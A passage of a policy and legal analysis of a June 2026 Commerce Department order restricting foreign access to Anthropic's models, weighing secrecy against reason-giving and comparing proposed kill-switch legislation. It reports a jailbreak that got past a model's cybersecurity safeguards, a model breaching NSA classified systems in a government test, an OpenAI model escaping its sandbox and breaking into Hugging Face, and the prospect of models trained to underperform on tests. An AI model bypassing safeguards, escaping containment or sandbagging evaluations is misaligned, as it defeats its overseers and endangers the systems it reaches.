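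If a judge accepted that the order burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, Commerce would have to justify restricting harmless answers along with dangerous ones. Commerce's best defense would be that Anthropic could not yet reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the judge would need evidence about the bypass to decide whether that was true.

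## Undisclosed reasons and what they cost

Legion dropped its suit after foreign users regained access to the models, so no judge got to ask for that evidence. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says the case is about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

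Outsiders can't know that Commerce acted without evidence, since it may have had good evidence and kept it to itself. An agency can withhold the order, its legal basis, the evidence that led officials to issue it, or the standard for lifting it. A company needs the order to know what it must stop doing, and its lawyers need the legal basis to judge whether the agency had the power to issue it. But no one can judge whether the order made sense without the evidence, and the company can't plan how to meet the standard for lifting the order without knowing what it is.

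It also matters whom officials don't tell, because telling a company about a flaw in its own model is much less risky than telling the public.

### Who knew what in June 2026

| | The order | Its legal basis | The evidence | The standard for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 12, by letter | June 12, in the letter | June 12, by phone only, though the company also had a report it believed was the basis | None in the letter. Officials' demands emerged in talks up to June 30 |
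| Congress | Press reports from June 12 | Press reports from June 15 | None known from Commerce. In July Kessler said who assesses models, but not what they found | None known |
| Courts | June 23, through Legion's complaint | June 23, as Legion understood it | None known before Legion dropped the suit | None known |
| Other developers | June 12, from Anthropic's announcement, with the text on June 16 | June 15, through Reuters | Unnamed officials from June 12, and Anthropic's account on June 30 | Conflicting remarks by officials from June 12. In August some companies saw the new review framework |
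| The public | The same | The same | The same | The same remarks, but not the framework |

Almost everything in the table came from Anthropic, journalists or unnamed officials. Commerce did not publish or explain the letter, and did not answer questions from Reuters about its legal authority. Congress may have learned more than the table shows, because committees can receive undisclosed classified briefings. If Commerce counts the June 12 order as an action under section 4817, the report to Congress that the section requires is due by December 9.

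Leaks revealed the order and its legal basis within four days, but even that short delay caused some confusion. Before the text came out, Just Security correctly inferred that Lutnick had used ECRA but described the wrong "is informed" power, the one for exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Readers relying on that account would have looked for the wrong kind of threat.

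The evidence and the standard for lifting the order stayed hidden for much longer, and for the most part they still are.

### Twelve questions from the House

Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, all House members, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In the letter, which Liccardo's office published, they asked twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, so secrecy alone was not a good reason for Commerce to say nothing. No reply appears to have become public.

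| What they asked | What has become known since |
|---|---|
| 1. Was this an "is informed" letter, and what other powers did Commerce use? | The leaked text cites sections 744.22(b) and 4817(b)(1) |
| 2. Did Commerce complete the interagency and public steps in section 4817? | Kessler said there was no interagency review and no need for one |
| 3. What facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use? | Nothing official |
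| 4. What technical evaluations supported the finding, and who took part? | Kessler pointed to CAISI, and an unnamed official to the NSA. Neither has published a report |
| 5. Did other models have the same capability, and did Commerce test them all to one standard? | An unnamed official said other models fell below the Mythos level. Commerce has published no results |
| 6. When and how did officials first raise concerns about this model? | By phone on June 12, at an hour the two sides dispute |
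| 7. Did they first ask for a pause or a fix, and did they share the facts? | They asked Anthropic to remove the models. The sides dispute how much they explained |
| 8. What criteria would lead Commerce to rescind the requirement? | None published in advance. The June 30 letter listed commitments by Anthropic |
| 9. What criteria would lead it to restore public access, and when? | None published in advance |
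| 10. What would Anthropic have to show to get a license, and how long would that take? | Nothing specific to these models. The general rule presumes denial |
| 11. Who decides whether access returns? | Lutnick signed the letters. Press accounts also give Trump, the NSA and the Pentagon a role |
| 12. Have other developers received such letters, and will Commerce write a general rule? | No other letter is known. Kessler expects more rules |

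The third and fifth questions matter most. The third asks for the finding that section 744.22 requires, and an answer to the fifth would help show whether restricting these two models reduced the risk at all.

Commerce had some excuse for missing the deadline. It had eight days to respond and was negotiating with Anthropic, and a public list of its minimum terms might have weakened its position. A letter from four members also has no legal force, unlike a committee's subpoena. But the talks ended on June 30, and most of the questions are about earlier events.

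### Kessler's testimony

Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had more leverage in July, when Jeffrey Kessler came to defend BIS's budget. According to S&P Global, BIS wanted $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

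When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belongs elsewhere in Commerce, and named CAISI. He added that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of leading models. That general statement doesn't establish that CAISI had tested the Amazon bypass before Lutnick signed the letter, less than a day after Amazon's warning. CAISI might have relied on its pre-launch testing, but that testing had not led officials to stop the release.

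When Kessler said that no interagency review took place, he meant the formal sign-off that other departments give to a license. Officials from the Treasury, Commerce and the White House had discussed the models for hours, and a White House official said in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* that they had run Amazon's findings past the NSA. Kessler is probably right that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the formal sign-off, but section 4817 has its own interagency process, so the second House question is still open.

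At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Even if he is right, BIS could have published its reasons for the June 12 order without writing any new regulation.

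### How the explanation changed

In his letter of June 12, Lutnick gave the official explanation, a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. That night an administration official gave a different emphasis in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, possibly within a few weeks.

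By the next day, the condition for lifting the control had changed. David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Anthropic could patch its own product but could not control how quickly the government secured its networks.

A third reason appeared the same day. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The story relied on one unnamed source. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, summarized it as a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found. The difference matters because Anthropic could respond to a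 jailbreak by improving its classifier, but would need to find and close the account to stop unauthorized access.

On June 14 a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness." Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reports that the calls had created a lack of trust. Several sources said officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything.

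Lutnick returned to the original reason on June 26, in the letter that eased the requirement. He wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it was still unclear how the company had addressed the administration's concerns. Kessler's account of an independent assessment came about three weeks later.

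Most of these explanations are compatible. A jailbreak could give a foreign military service abilities it should not have, which would be a diversion risk. Anthropic's reluctance to act could explain why officials stopped asking and issued an order. Government testers could have assessed the danger. Different officials might have stressed different parts of the same explanation.

The explanations imply different standards for lifting the order. If the problem was the government's own networks, Commerce should have waited until they were secure. If it was the jailbreak, a patch should have been enough. Neither step would have dealt with a Chinese group that already had access, and an official who had lost trust in the company might want promises about its future conduct. Anthropic provided both a patch and promises, so the outcome doesn't show which concern was decisive.

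Journalists also tried to explain the ban. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had briefed him on a test in which Mythos broke into "almost all" of the agency's classified systems within hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* presented this as helping to explain the ban. A US official then told the Associated Press that the model had found flaws during a government exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the official did not say the model had exploited them within hours. The test would explain the remark about hardening government systems better than Amazon's report does, but Lutnick did not mention the test in his letter, so the connection is a guess.

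### What a company can't answer or repair

One argument that undisclosed reasons weaken accountability is that Anthropic can't correct a mistake by officials or fix a real fault if it doesn't know what the officials believe.

On June 12, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. But the company had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and it described the technique as asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. That was enough for its engineers to start on a new classifier. For the Amazon bypass, the missing explanation probably slowed the repair and left the company less certain, but it did not make a repair impossible.

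The suspected Chinese access is a much better example of the harm undisclosed reasons can do. Anthropic learned of the suspicion from the news, and says officials never raised it during the talks about the jailbreak and the controls. If officials did suspect a particular group, telling Anthropic would have let it search its records and either close the account or show that they were wrong.

Urgency can justify a brief explanation on the first day, because an official who thinks a hostile service may be using a model that afternoon shouldn't wait for a polished memo. But adding a sentence to Lutnick's letter to name the technique would have taken only minutes. By June 25 the talks had been going on for almost two weeks, so urgency no longer explained why Commerce had not put its reasons in writing.

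The need to protect intelligence sources is a stronger objection. If officials learned about the Chinese group from an intercepted message and then named the account, the group might realize that someone was reading its messages. Anthropic also has many employees, any of whom might leak the information. Officials can sometimes ask a company to cut off a customer without saying how they know about it, but even that request might expose the source if only one source could have known about the account.

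### Who might be next

Other developers who want to avoid a similar order need to know what prompted this one. The closest thing to a standard came from the official who told Axios on June 13 that any model at or above the Mythos level would have to go through the administration. "Mythos level" is not a measurement, so a developer whose model is better than Mythos at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them can't tell whether the model meets that standard.

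Within a week, competitors worried that officials would impose similar "quasi-arbitrary measures" on them, according to *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that customers were also concerned. In Nolan's article, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 before launch, but that did not prevent the order.

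In June, however, OpenAI let the government test GPT-5.6 and delayed the full release at the government's request. Kessler clearly hoped that fear of BIS would lead other companies to cooperate. Fear may make a company hand over a model for testing, but it is less likely to make the company volunteer a weakness that officials haven't found, particularly if the company can't predict what they will do with the information.

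The uncertainty also affects foreign buyers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the lesson for foreign governments and companies as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government was willing to cut foreign users off from the best American models "arbitrarily and abruptly". He thought the order showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the administration's program to promote American AI abroad.

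Some of this damage would have occurred even if Lutnick had published a long explanation. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control, and an explanation would not have changed that. But it could have helped a French hospital estimate how likely another shutdown was, and whether using a less capable model would protect it.

Confidentiality was not protecting anything Anthropic wanted kept private. The company announced the order itself within hours and called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials might still defend private letters as a way to protect companies. Many exporters would probably choose privacy, because customers and rivals would learn from a published finding that a product has a serious weakness, and may remember it long after the company has fixed it. But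 Commerce could have described the capability it was worried about without naming a company.

A harder objection to publishing criteria is that a precise threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it, or to train a model to do badly on the test. Some vagueness might keep them more careful. But if officials publish no criteria at all, even a careful developer has to guess which precautions will count.

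### Comparing similar cases

One way to check an official's judgment is to see whether the official treats similar cases alike. In June, nobody outside the government could do that properly. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model, while Anthropic described a few minor bugs that other models could also find. Fable 5 was a different case from GPT-5.5 if Fox Business was right, but if Anthropic was right, there was little reason to restrict one and not the other.

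The order's coverage of Anthropic's own models was also hard to explain. It included Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, although only selected organizations could use either one and Mythos Preview had set the "Mythos level". Officials may have trusted the older access program because they had approved many of its members, thought Mythos 5 was much more capable, or forgotten about Mythos Preview in the rush.

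A court can require an agency to give a reason for its decision where ordinary judicial review applies. In August, the D.C. Circuit partly overturned a Defense Department victory over a drone maker that the department had labeled a Chinese military company, because the court found no publicly stated reason for the department's decision, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. Congress has largely exempted Commerce's export controls from that kind of review, so voluntary disclosure matters more for them than for most government decisions.

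The main objection is that a detailed comparison would help attackers by showing which bypass works on which model, and so which model is weakest. That is a good reason to withhold the prompts and any working exploits, but a weaker reason to withhold success rates, which Britain's AI Security Institute publishes for its own hacking tests. Officials could at least have said whether they had run the same test on every leading model, since that would have given attackers almost no help.

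### Telling a pretext from a threat

Officials can send the same unexplained letter whether they are responding to a real threat or acting on a grudge. Secrecy is only weak evidence of bad faith, because honest officials often have to keep their reasons secret too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider starts out 30% sure the June 12 order was a pretext. Honest officials in such an emergency would send a letter without reasons 60% of the time, and officials with a pretext would do so 90% of the time. After seeing the letter, the outsider should be about 39% sure:

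(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

Suppose officials let independent testers check the bypass, and the testers confirm that it is serious. If both would happen in 80% of honest cases and 10% of pretexts, the outsider's estimate of the chance of a pretext falls to about 7%. Honest officials therefore have a lot to gain from disclosing evidence that others can check, and they lose trust by keeping it secret, even when they are right.

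The suspicion obviously came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which a California judge found in August that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. Ball wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

Officials' remarks gave the suspicion some support. The word "recklessness" and the complaints about trust concern the company's attitude, while section 744.22 concerns the risk of military-intelligence use. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides "speak in different languages" and that Anthropic had not made enough effort to appreciate their ideological differences. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick addressed his June 12 letter to Amodei but his June 30 letter to Tom Brown. The firm,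 which represented Legion, interprets the change as a way around the political friction, but the evidence is thin because Brown had been handling the talks.

There is also considerable evidence against retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, an investor in the company. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said the problem should be easy to resolve, and Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The order left the company's other models on sale, although an administration trying to ruin the company could have restricted all of them. Two weeks after the order, officials also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with them, to limit its next release. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that the D.C. Circuit later upheld the parallel designation, which makes even the Pentagon dispute less damning than it looked in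 August.

Uren's explanation lies between the two. He thinks Anthropic brushed off officials who already disliked it, and that data and expert testimony would never have persuaded them. On this view, the jailbreak was a real concern, but bad relations made the response harsher. This explanation fits the public facts better than planned revenge. The harsher response would also be partly defensible, because a provider that won't act quickly on a warning is riskier than one that will.

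If officials had acted on distrust instead of an assessment of the danger, that would still be a problem. They could largely answer that concern with a CAISI or NSA analysis, dated before 5:21 pm on June 12, showing what they thought the bypass could do and how other models compared. They could present it in the classified session that the House members offered.

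## Giving reasons while protecting secrets

Commerce could have answered the House in a classified session without revealing anything to a foreign intelligence service, but Anthropic still would not have learned the reasons. Governments have long had the same problem explaining their decisions to terrorism suspects and foreign investors. Courts have made them disclose more than they wanted to, but usually years after the decision.

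### The wind farms in Oregon

In March 2012 Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, bought four small firms that held the rights to build wind farms in Oregon. One site was near a Navy base that trains drone pilots (Martin 2015, *CFIUS*). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, froze the project. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell, and nobody showed the company the evidence.

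The statute bars courts from reviewing a President's decision to block a purchase. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this bar does not cover a constitutional challenge to the procedure. It also held that, before the President acts, the government must tell the company about the planned action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it rebut that evidence. Classified evidence can stay secret. The government pointed out that Ralls had met officials, answered their questions and submitted material, but the court replied that Ralls never had the opportunity to "tailor its submission" to the government's concerns. Anthropic made much the same complaint about the phone calls of June 12.

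Section 4821 of ECRA doesn't block constitutional claims, so Anthropic could have cited *Ralls*. But due process protects only life, liberty and property, and Ralls had a clear property interest because it owned its companies outright. Anthropic owns its models and has contracts with customers, which can also count as property. Commerce would answer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, as the Supreme Court said in 1904. Judges also let the government act first in an emergency and hear objections afterward. At best, citing *Ralls* would probably have got Anthropic the unclassified evidence some days after the shutdown.

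Ralls waited 26 months for the documents. In November 2014 the government handed over 3,487 pages and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The order to sell did not change. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* notes that neither court showed interest in second-guessing the security judgment. The parties settled in 2015, and Ralls sold the rights to an investor whom CFIUS accepted.

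The rule also has an obvious gap, since officials can avoid disclosing a document by classifying it. If the case against Fable 5 consisted mostly of a private company's test report, much of it was probably unclassified on June 12, but an NSA assessment of the same report would have been classified.

### Yassin Kadi's summary of reasons

European judges have demanded more. In October 2001 the United States designated Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism. The United Nations put him on its sanctions list five days later, and the European Union froze his assets. Kadi won a first case in 2008 because nobody had told him the reasons. The European Commission then sent him a summary written by the UN's sanctions committee, considered his reply, and kept him on the list, so he sued again.

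In the second ruling, *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013), usually called *Kadi II*, the European Court of Justice held that the authority must give the person individual, specific and concrete reasons and examine any reply impartially. If the person sues, the authority must show that its reasons are well founded. The court can ask for the evidence, "confidential or not", and the authority can't withhold it from the court on grounds of secrecy, although security may justify keeping some of it from the person. If the authority doesn't produce the evidence, the court disregards any reason that the remaining material doesn't support. One well-supported reason is enough to uphold the measure.

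European officials may therefore keep a secret, but they may have to drop any reason that depends on it. In Kadi's case, the judges examined the allegations one at a time and found none substantiated, as European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) recounts. The Commission, which had to defend the freeze, couldn't have done much better because it had only ever had the UN's summary. Any governments that held intelligence had not given it to the Commission.

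The remedy was also slow. The judgment came almost 12 years after the freeze, and the UN had already lifted its own restrictions in 2012, according to FDD's *Europe’s Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013).

Lutnick's letter would have failed this test, because it named two products and repeated the risk described in the regulation. But *Kadi II* doesn't require advance notice of a first listing, since a warning would give the person time to move their money. By that standard, Commerce could have sent the letter on June 12 and given the reasons within a few days.

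### Closed hearings in Britain

British judges can hear secret evidence in a closed session, without the person it concerns or that person's lawyers. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, represents the person's interests. The advocate can talk freely with the person before reading the secret file, but afterward needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government can object. Parliament set up this system in 1997 for deportation cases and extended it to ordinary civil claims in 2013.

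An advocate who can't ask the suspect about secret evidence is often not much use. If the file records that the suspect met a bomb maker in Leeds on a certain Tuesday, the advocate has no way of finding out whether the suspect was in hospital that day. *AF (No. 3)* (2009) concerned control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could go and whom they could meet. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government must tell a suspect enough about the allegations to let the suspect give the advocate effective instructions. The government could still withhold its sources and the details of its evidence.

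If the government won't disclose that much, it can't rely on the allegation. The Home Secretary revoked AF's control order rather than tell him more. The public can't tell whether the ruling freed a dangerous man or one who should never have been under the order.

A later case resembles Anthropic's more closely. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear program. The Supreme Court heard the bank's challenge in 2013 and, at the government's request, held the first closed hearing in its history. The judges later said the secret material had made no difference. They struck down the order, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed, and partly because it had not let the bank respond first. A British judge might likewise have asked Commerce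 why it singled out Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5.

Many special advocates opposed extending closed hearings to civil claims and called the procedure inherently unfair. That criticism is reasonable where the alternative is an open trial. But when officials suspected that a China-linked group had access to Mythos, the realistic alternative to a closed hearing was for Anthropic to read about the suspicion in the news. An advocate could at least have asked how officials connected the group to an account. Anthropic would have had to learn roughly what kind of account they meant, and an intelligence agency might not have agreed to disclose that much.

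### Telling Congress, or telling everyone later

Officials can also explain their decisions to Congress in secret. The affected company doesn't learn the reasons, but members of Congress can cut budgets, change the law, or tell officials in private that their reasons are poor. The law professor Ashley Deeks describes several duties to give Congress reasons in secret in *Secret Reason-Giving*. For example, a President who delays telling the intelligence committees about a covert action must give them a reason for the delay.

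Members of Congress can't do much with a briefing they aren't equipped to judge. After Senator Jay Rockefeller was briefed on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in 2003, he wrote to Vice President Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because the rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers. The public learned of the program from the press two years later. A briefing on a jailbreak would have the same weakness if neither the members nor their advisers could interpret the test results.

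Reasons published after the danger has passed can reach the whole public, but only if someone wrote them down. The Obama administration's policy on targeted killing was top secret at first but later became public. Deeks points out that if the policy had stayed informal, there would have been no document to request under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials who expect eventual disclosure may also be more careful when they make decisions.

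But it can take decades before outsiders can check a claim of secrecy. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilian engineers, ruling that it might reveal military secrets. When the families read the report around 2000, they found maintenance failures and nothing about the secret equipment on board. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have meant to protect details of the plane itself.

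Commerce doesn't need to wait that long. Anthropic has blocked the technique in Amazon's report and described it publicly, so little about it still needs protection. Any intelligence about the China-linked group, though, may need protection for years.

### Whether secret reasons discipline anyone

Deeks argues that writing down secret reasons leads to better decisions than giving no reasons, even if no outsider reads them, though she accepts that public reasons are nearly always better. An official who has to justify an order must collect facts and check the statute, and colleagues in other departments then look for weaknesses. A written reason also constrains the next decision, because people who remember it will expect similar cases to be decided the same way. Officials also tend to ask how their reasoning would look on the front page of the *Washington Post*, since a badly reasoned decision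 is more likely to leak.

On June 12, such a memo would have had to explain which bypasses justify taking a model away from foreign users. Someone at CAISI could then have asked whether the same explanation applied to GPT-5.5.

The main objection, which Deeks discusses at length, is that this is a weak constraint, because the readers may share the writer's assumptions or have no power to push back. Under President George W. Bush, Justice Department lawyers wrote secret opinions that gave plenty of reasons for approving harsh interrogation techniques, and other officials relied on them for several years. Secret reasoning can also give the public false comfort, because officials can say they deliberated carefully when they only copied phrases from the statute. Lutnick's letter did little more than repeat the statute's wording.

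Deeks also considers whether writing reasons takes too long. She answers that governments seldom have to act so fast that they can't write them, and that even after September 11 the Bush administration took several weeks to begin military operations. Commerce acted about a day after Amazon's warning, so lack of time is a better excuse here than in most of her cases, but officials could still have written a one-page memo in an hour.

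Her argument seems right about haste and inconsistency, but much less convincing when everyone involved already agrees. A memo would probably have improved the order if officials restricted Fable 5 mainly because they were rushed. But if they did it because they distrusted Anthropic, the same people would have read the memo, and it might only have led to a better-written version of the same order.

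### A summary for June 12

Commerce could have attached something like this to the letter. The findings and promises are invented where officials have not disclosed their own.

> On June 11 a company that had tested Claude Fable 5 reported a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model found flaws in software and in one case wrote code to exploit one. We believe that military intelligence services covered by section 744.22 could reach the model through accounts in other countries. We have not yet tested whether the method works on unreported flaws, or whether other public models can do the same. We will lift the requirement for Fable 5 when CAISI confirms a fix, and will review the requirement by June 19 in any case. You may reply in writing at any time.

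An attacker would have learned from the draft that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, but the model was about to go offline. Anthropic's statement that night revealed more, because it described the technique. That description could have helped someone try the technique on GPT-5.5, which stayed online, so the draft leaves it out. Officials could have given Anthropic the exact prompts separately. A foreign service already using the bypass would have learned that someone had noticed, but it would have learned that from the shutdown anyway.

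The summary would have caused problems mostly for the government. Admitting that nobody had tested other models would have looked bad in the press and in court, and a review date would have forced officials to decide something by June 19. An official might dislike the summary for these reasons, but neither has to do with protecting secrets.

The draft also gives no reason for restricting Mythos 5, because the Amazon bypass was irrelevant to that model. An official finishing the summary would have had to find another ground or take Mythos 5 out of the order, the kind of correction Deeks expects writing to produce. The official might instead have written, "We have further, classified grounds for restricting Mythos 5." That sentence would probably be enough under *Ralls*, but it wouldn't be under *Kadi II* or *AF (No. 3)*.

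### Proposals for a statutory power

On June 10, two days before the letter, Dario Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. He limited the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework, much of which is a list of options for lawmakers.

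Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23. The bill came after an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during testing and broke into the startup Hugging Face, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The terms below come from the July 13 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

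| | June 12 letter | Anthropic's framework | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding by the developer or an outside evaluator of significant catastrophic risk | A "covered incident", such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage |
| Decision-maker | Commerce | An agency, which might have to ask a court | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
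| Evidence | None in the letter | Mostly public risk reports and outside reviews | The Secretary reports the determination to Congress, but need not show the company any evidence |
| Notice | The letter itself, effective at once | A lawsuit, if lawmakers choose court enforcement | The order itself. The company then tells its users where practicable |
| Appeal | A license application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | Expedited court review | A petition within 48 hours, which the Secretary has five days to decide, and the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
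| Expiry | "Until further notice" | Emergency measures could lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them | None |

The Kill Switch Act improves on the June procedure mainly by letting a company appeal to a court, and the draft has no counterpart to section 4821. But a petition would not suspend the order, the Secretary's silence would count as a refusal, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company might also have to write its petition without knowing the evidence, which is the problem Ralls had. The Secretary's report to Congress has no deadline. The draft does require any action to be "proportionate", and it requires officials writing the rules to consider milder steps, such as disabling one capability or moving users to an older model.

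The bill probably wouldn't have covered the events of June. Amazon's researchers got a model to do what they asked, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that this exclusion also covers the escapes that prompted the bill. That may overstate the exclusion, because the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as happening in a controlled environment, and a model that has escaped onto the internet has arguably left one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied.

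Under Anthropic's framework, most of the reasoning would be public before any order, because developers and outside evaluators would already have published their assessments. Anthropic also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That would make it much harder for the agency to punish a company out of spite, but it would also stop the agency from acting on intelligence that no evaluator has seen, such as the evidence officials say they had about a China-linked group. The framework also depends heavily on evaluators whom the developer hires. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and proposes rating evaluators publicly and assigning them at random.

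Anthropic is an interested party. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework partly addresses this concern by exempting developers with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue, unless they spend over $1 billion a year on research. Officials could also say that they used the only law they had, and that Amodei had conceded the main point, that the government should be able to take a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic can reply that he had asked for outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, and that the letter came with neither.

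The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a weaker system proposed by OpenAI. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Because officials couldn't order a developer to hold back a model, they would rarely need to defend a secret order.

Moran has also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, described in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to Commerce within seven days, and Commerce would have to tell Congress about the most serious within 48 hours. Congress would then hear about some dangers from Commerce instead of the press, but the description doesn't mention a duty to explain an order.

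The Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act but not ECRA, so Commerce could still send another letter like Lutnick's. A short bill aimed at such letters might require Commerce to provide an unclassified summary of its reasons within three days and a classified version to the relevant committees. It might also let a letter's requirement lapse after two weeks unless other departments agreed to extend it. Commerce could still have acted on the night of June 12 under those terms.

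### The case against such a power

The CyberScoop piece argues that a mandatory kill switch is a deliberate weakness. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA designed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. If banks and power grids come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could turn them all off.

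This is a fair worry about software running on customers' own machines. It's weaker for a hosted model because the provider can already turn it off, as Anthropic did on June 12, though no statute required an off switch.

Another question in the piece is why a foreign government would run American agents that Washington can shut down. The June order had already raised this worry among foreign buyers. A clear statute might reassure some of them by limiting when a shutdown could happen, but it would confirm the fears of others.

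Another objection is that officials may not know enough to use the power well. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated tradeoffs, and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is hard to control. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to act on. Someone who thinks officials misjudged the Amazon bypass could agree with him about the risks and still not trust the government with this power.

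The most serious objection is that officials can use the power without issuing an order. Steptoe observed that companies could bargain over the conditions for a purchase before CFIUS claimed that it could issue orders on its own. Afterward, the threat of an order was often enough to make them accept the committee's conditions. An AI company facing the same threat might delay a release, drop a customer or soften its criticism of the administration. There would be no decision to appeal and no reasons to disclose, and none of the safeguards in the table would apply to informal pressure such as a phone call.

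Congress can't remove that pressure just by rejecting the Kill Switch Act, because Commerce already has a way to shut down a hosted model and has used it. Opponents who want the government to have no such power would also have to persuade Congress to narrow section 4817 and the authority behind "is informed" letters.

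## How such controls have been reversed

Commerce imposed the June 12 order by private letter and ended it the same way, in two steps. A June 26 letter partially reversed the restriction on Anthropic, and a June 30 letter ended the requirement completely. In July S&P Global wrote that the agency had "partially reversed" the restriction, which describes only the first letter. Reporters usually say that a government has "lifted" a control, but the word can refer to several different legal acts, and a company that confuses them can break the law.

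### What each kind of reversal leaves in force

| Form | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Easing | The agency exempts some buyers, items or countries | The requirement for everything else, with the same penalties |
| Non-enforcement | The agency announces that it won't punish violations | The whole requirement, which officials can start enforcing again without changing a word |
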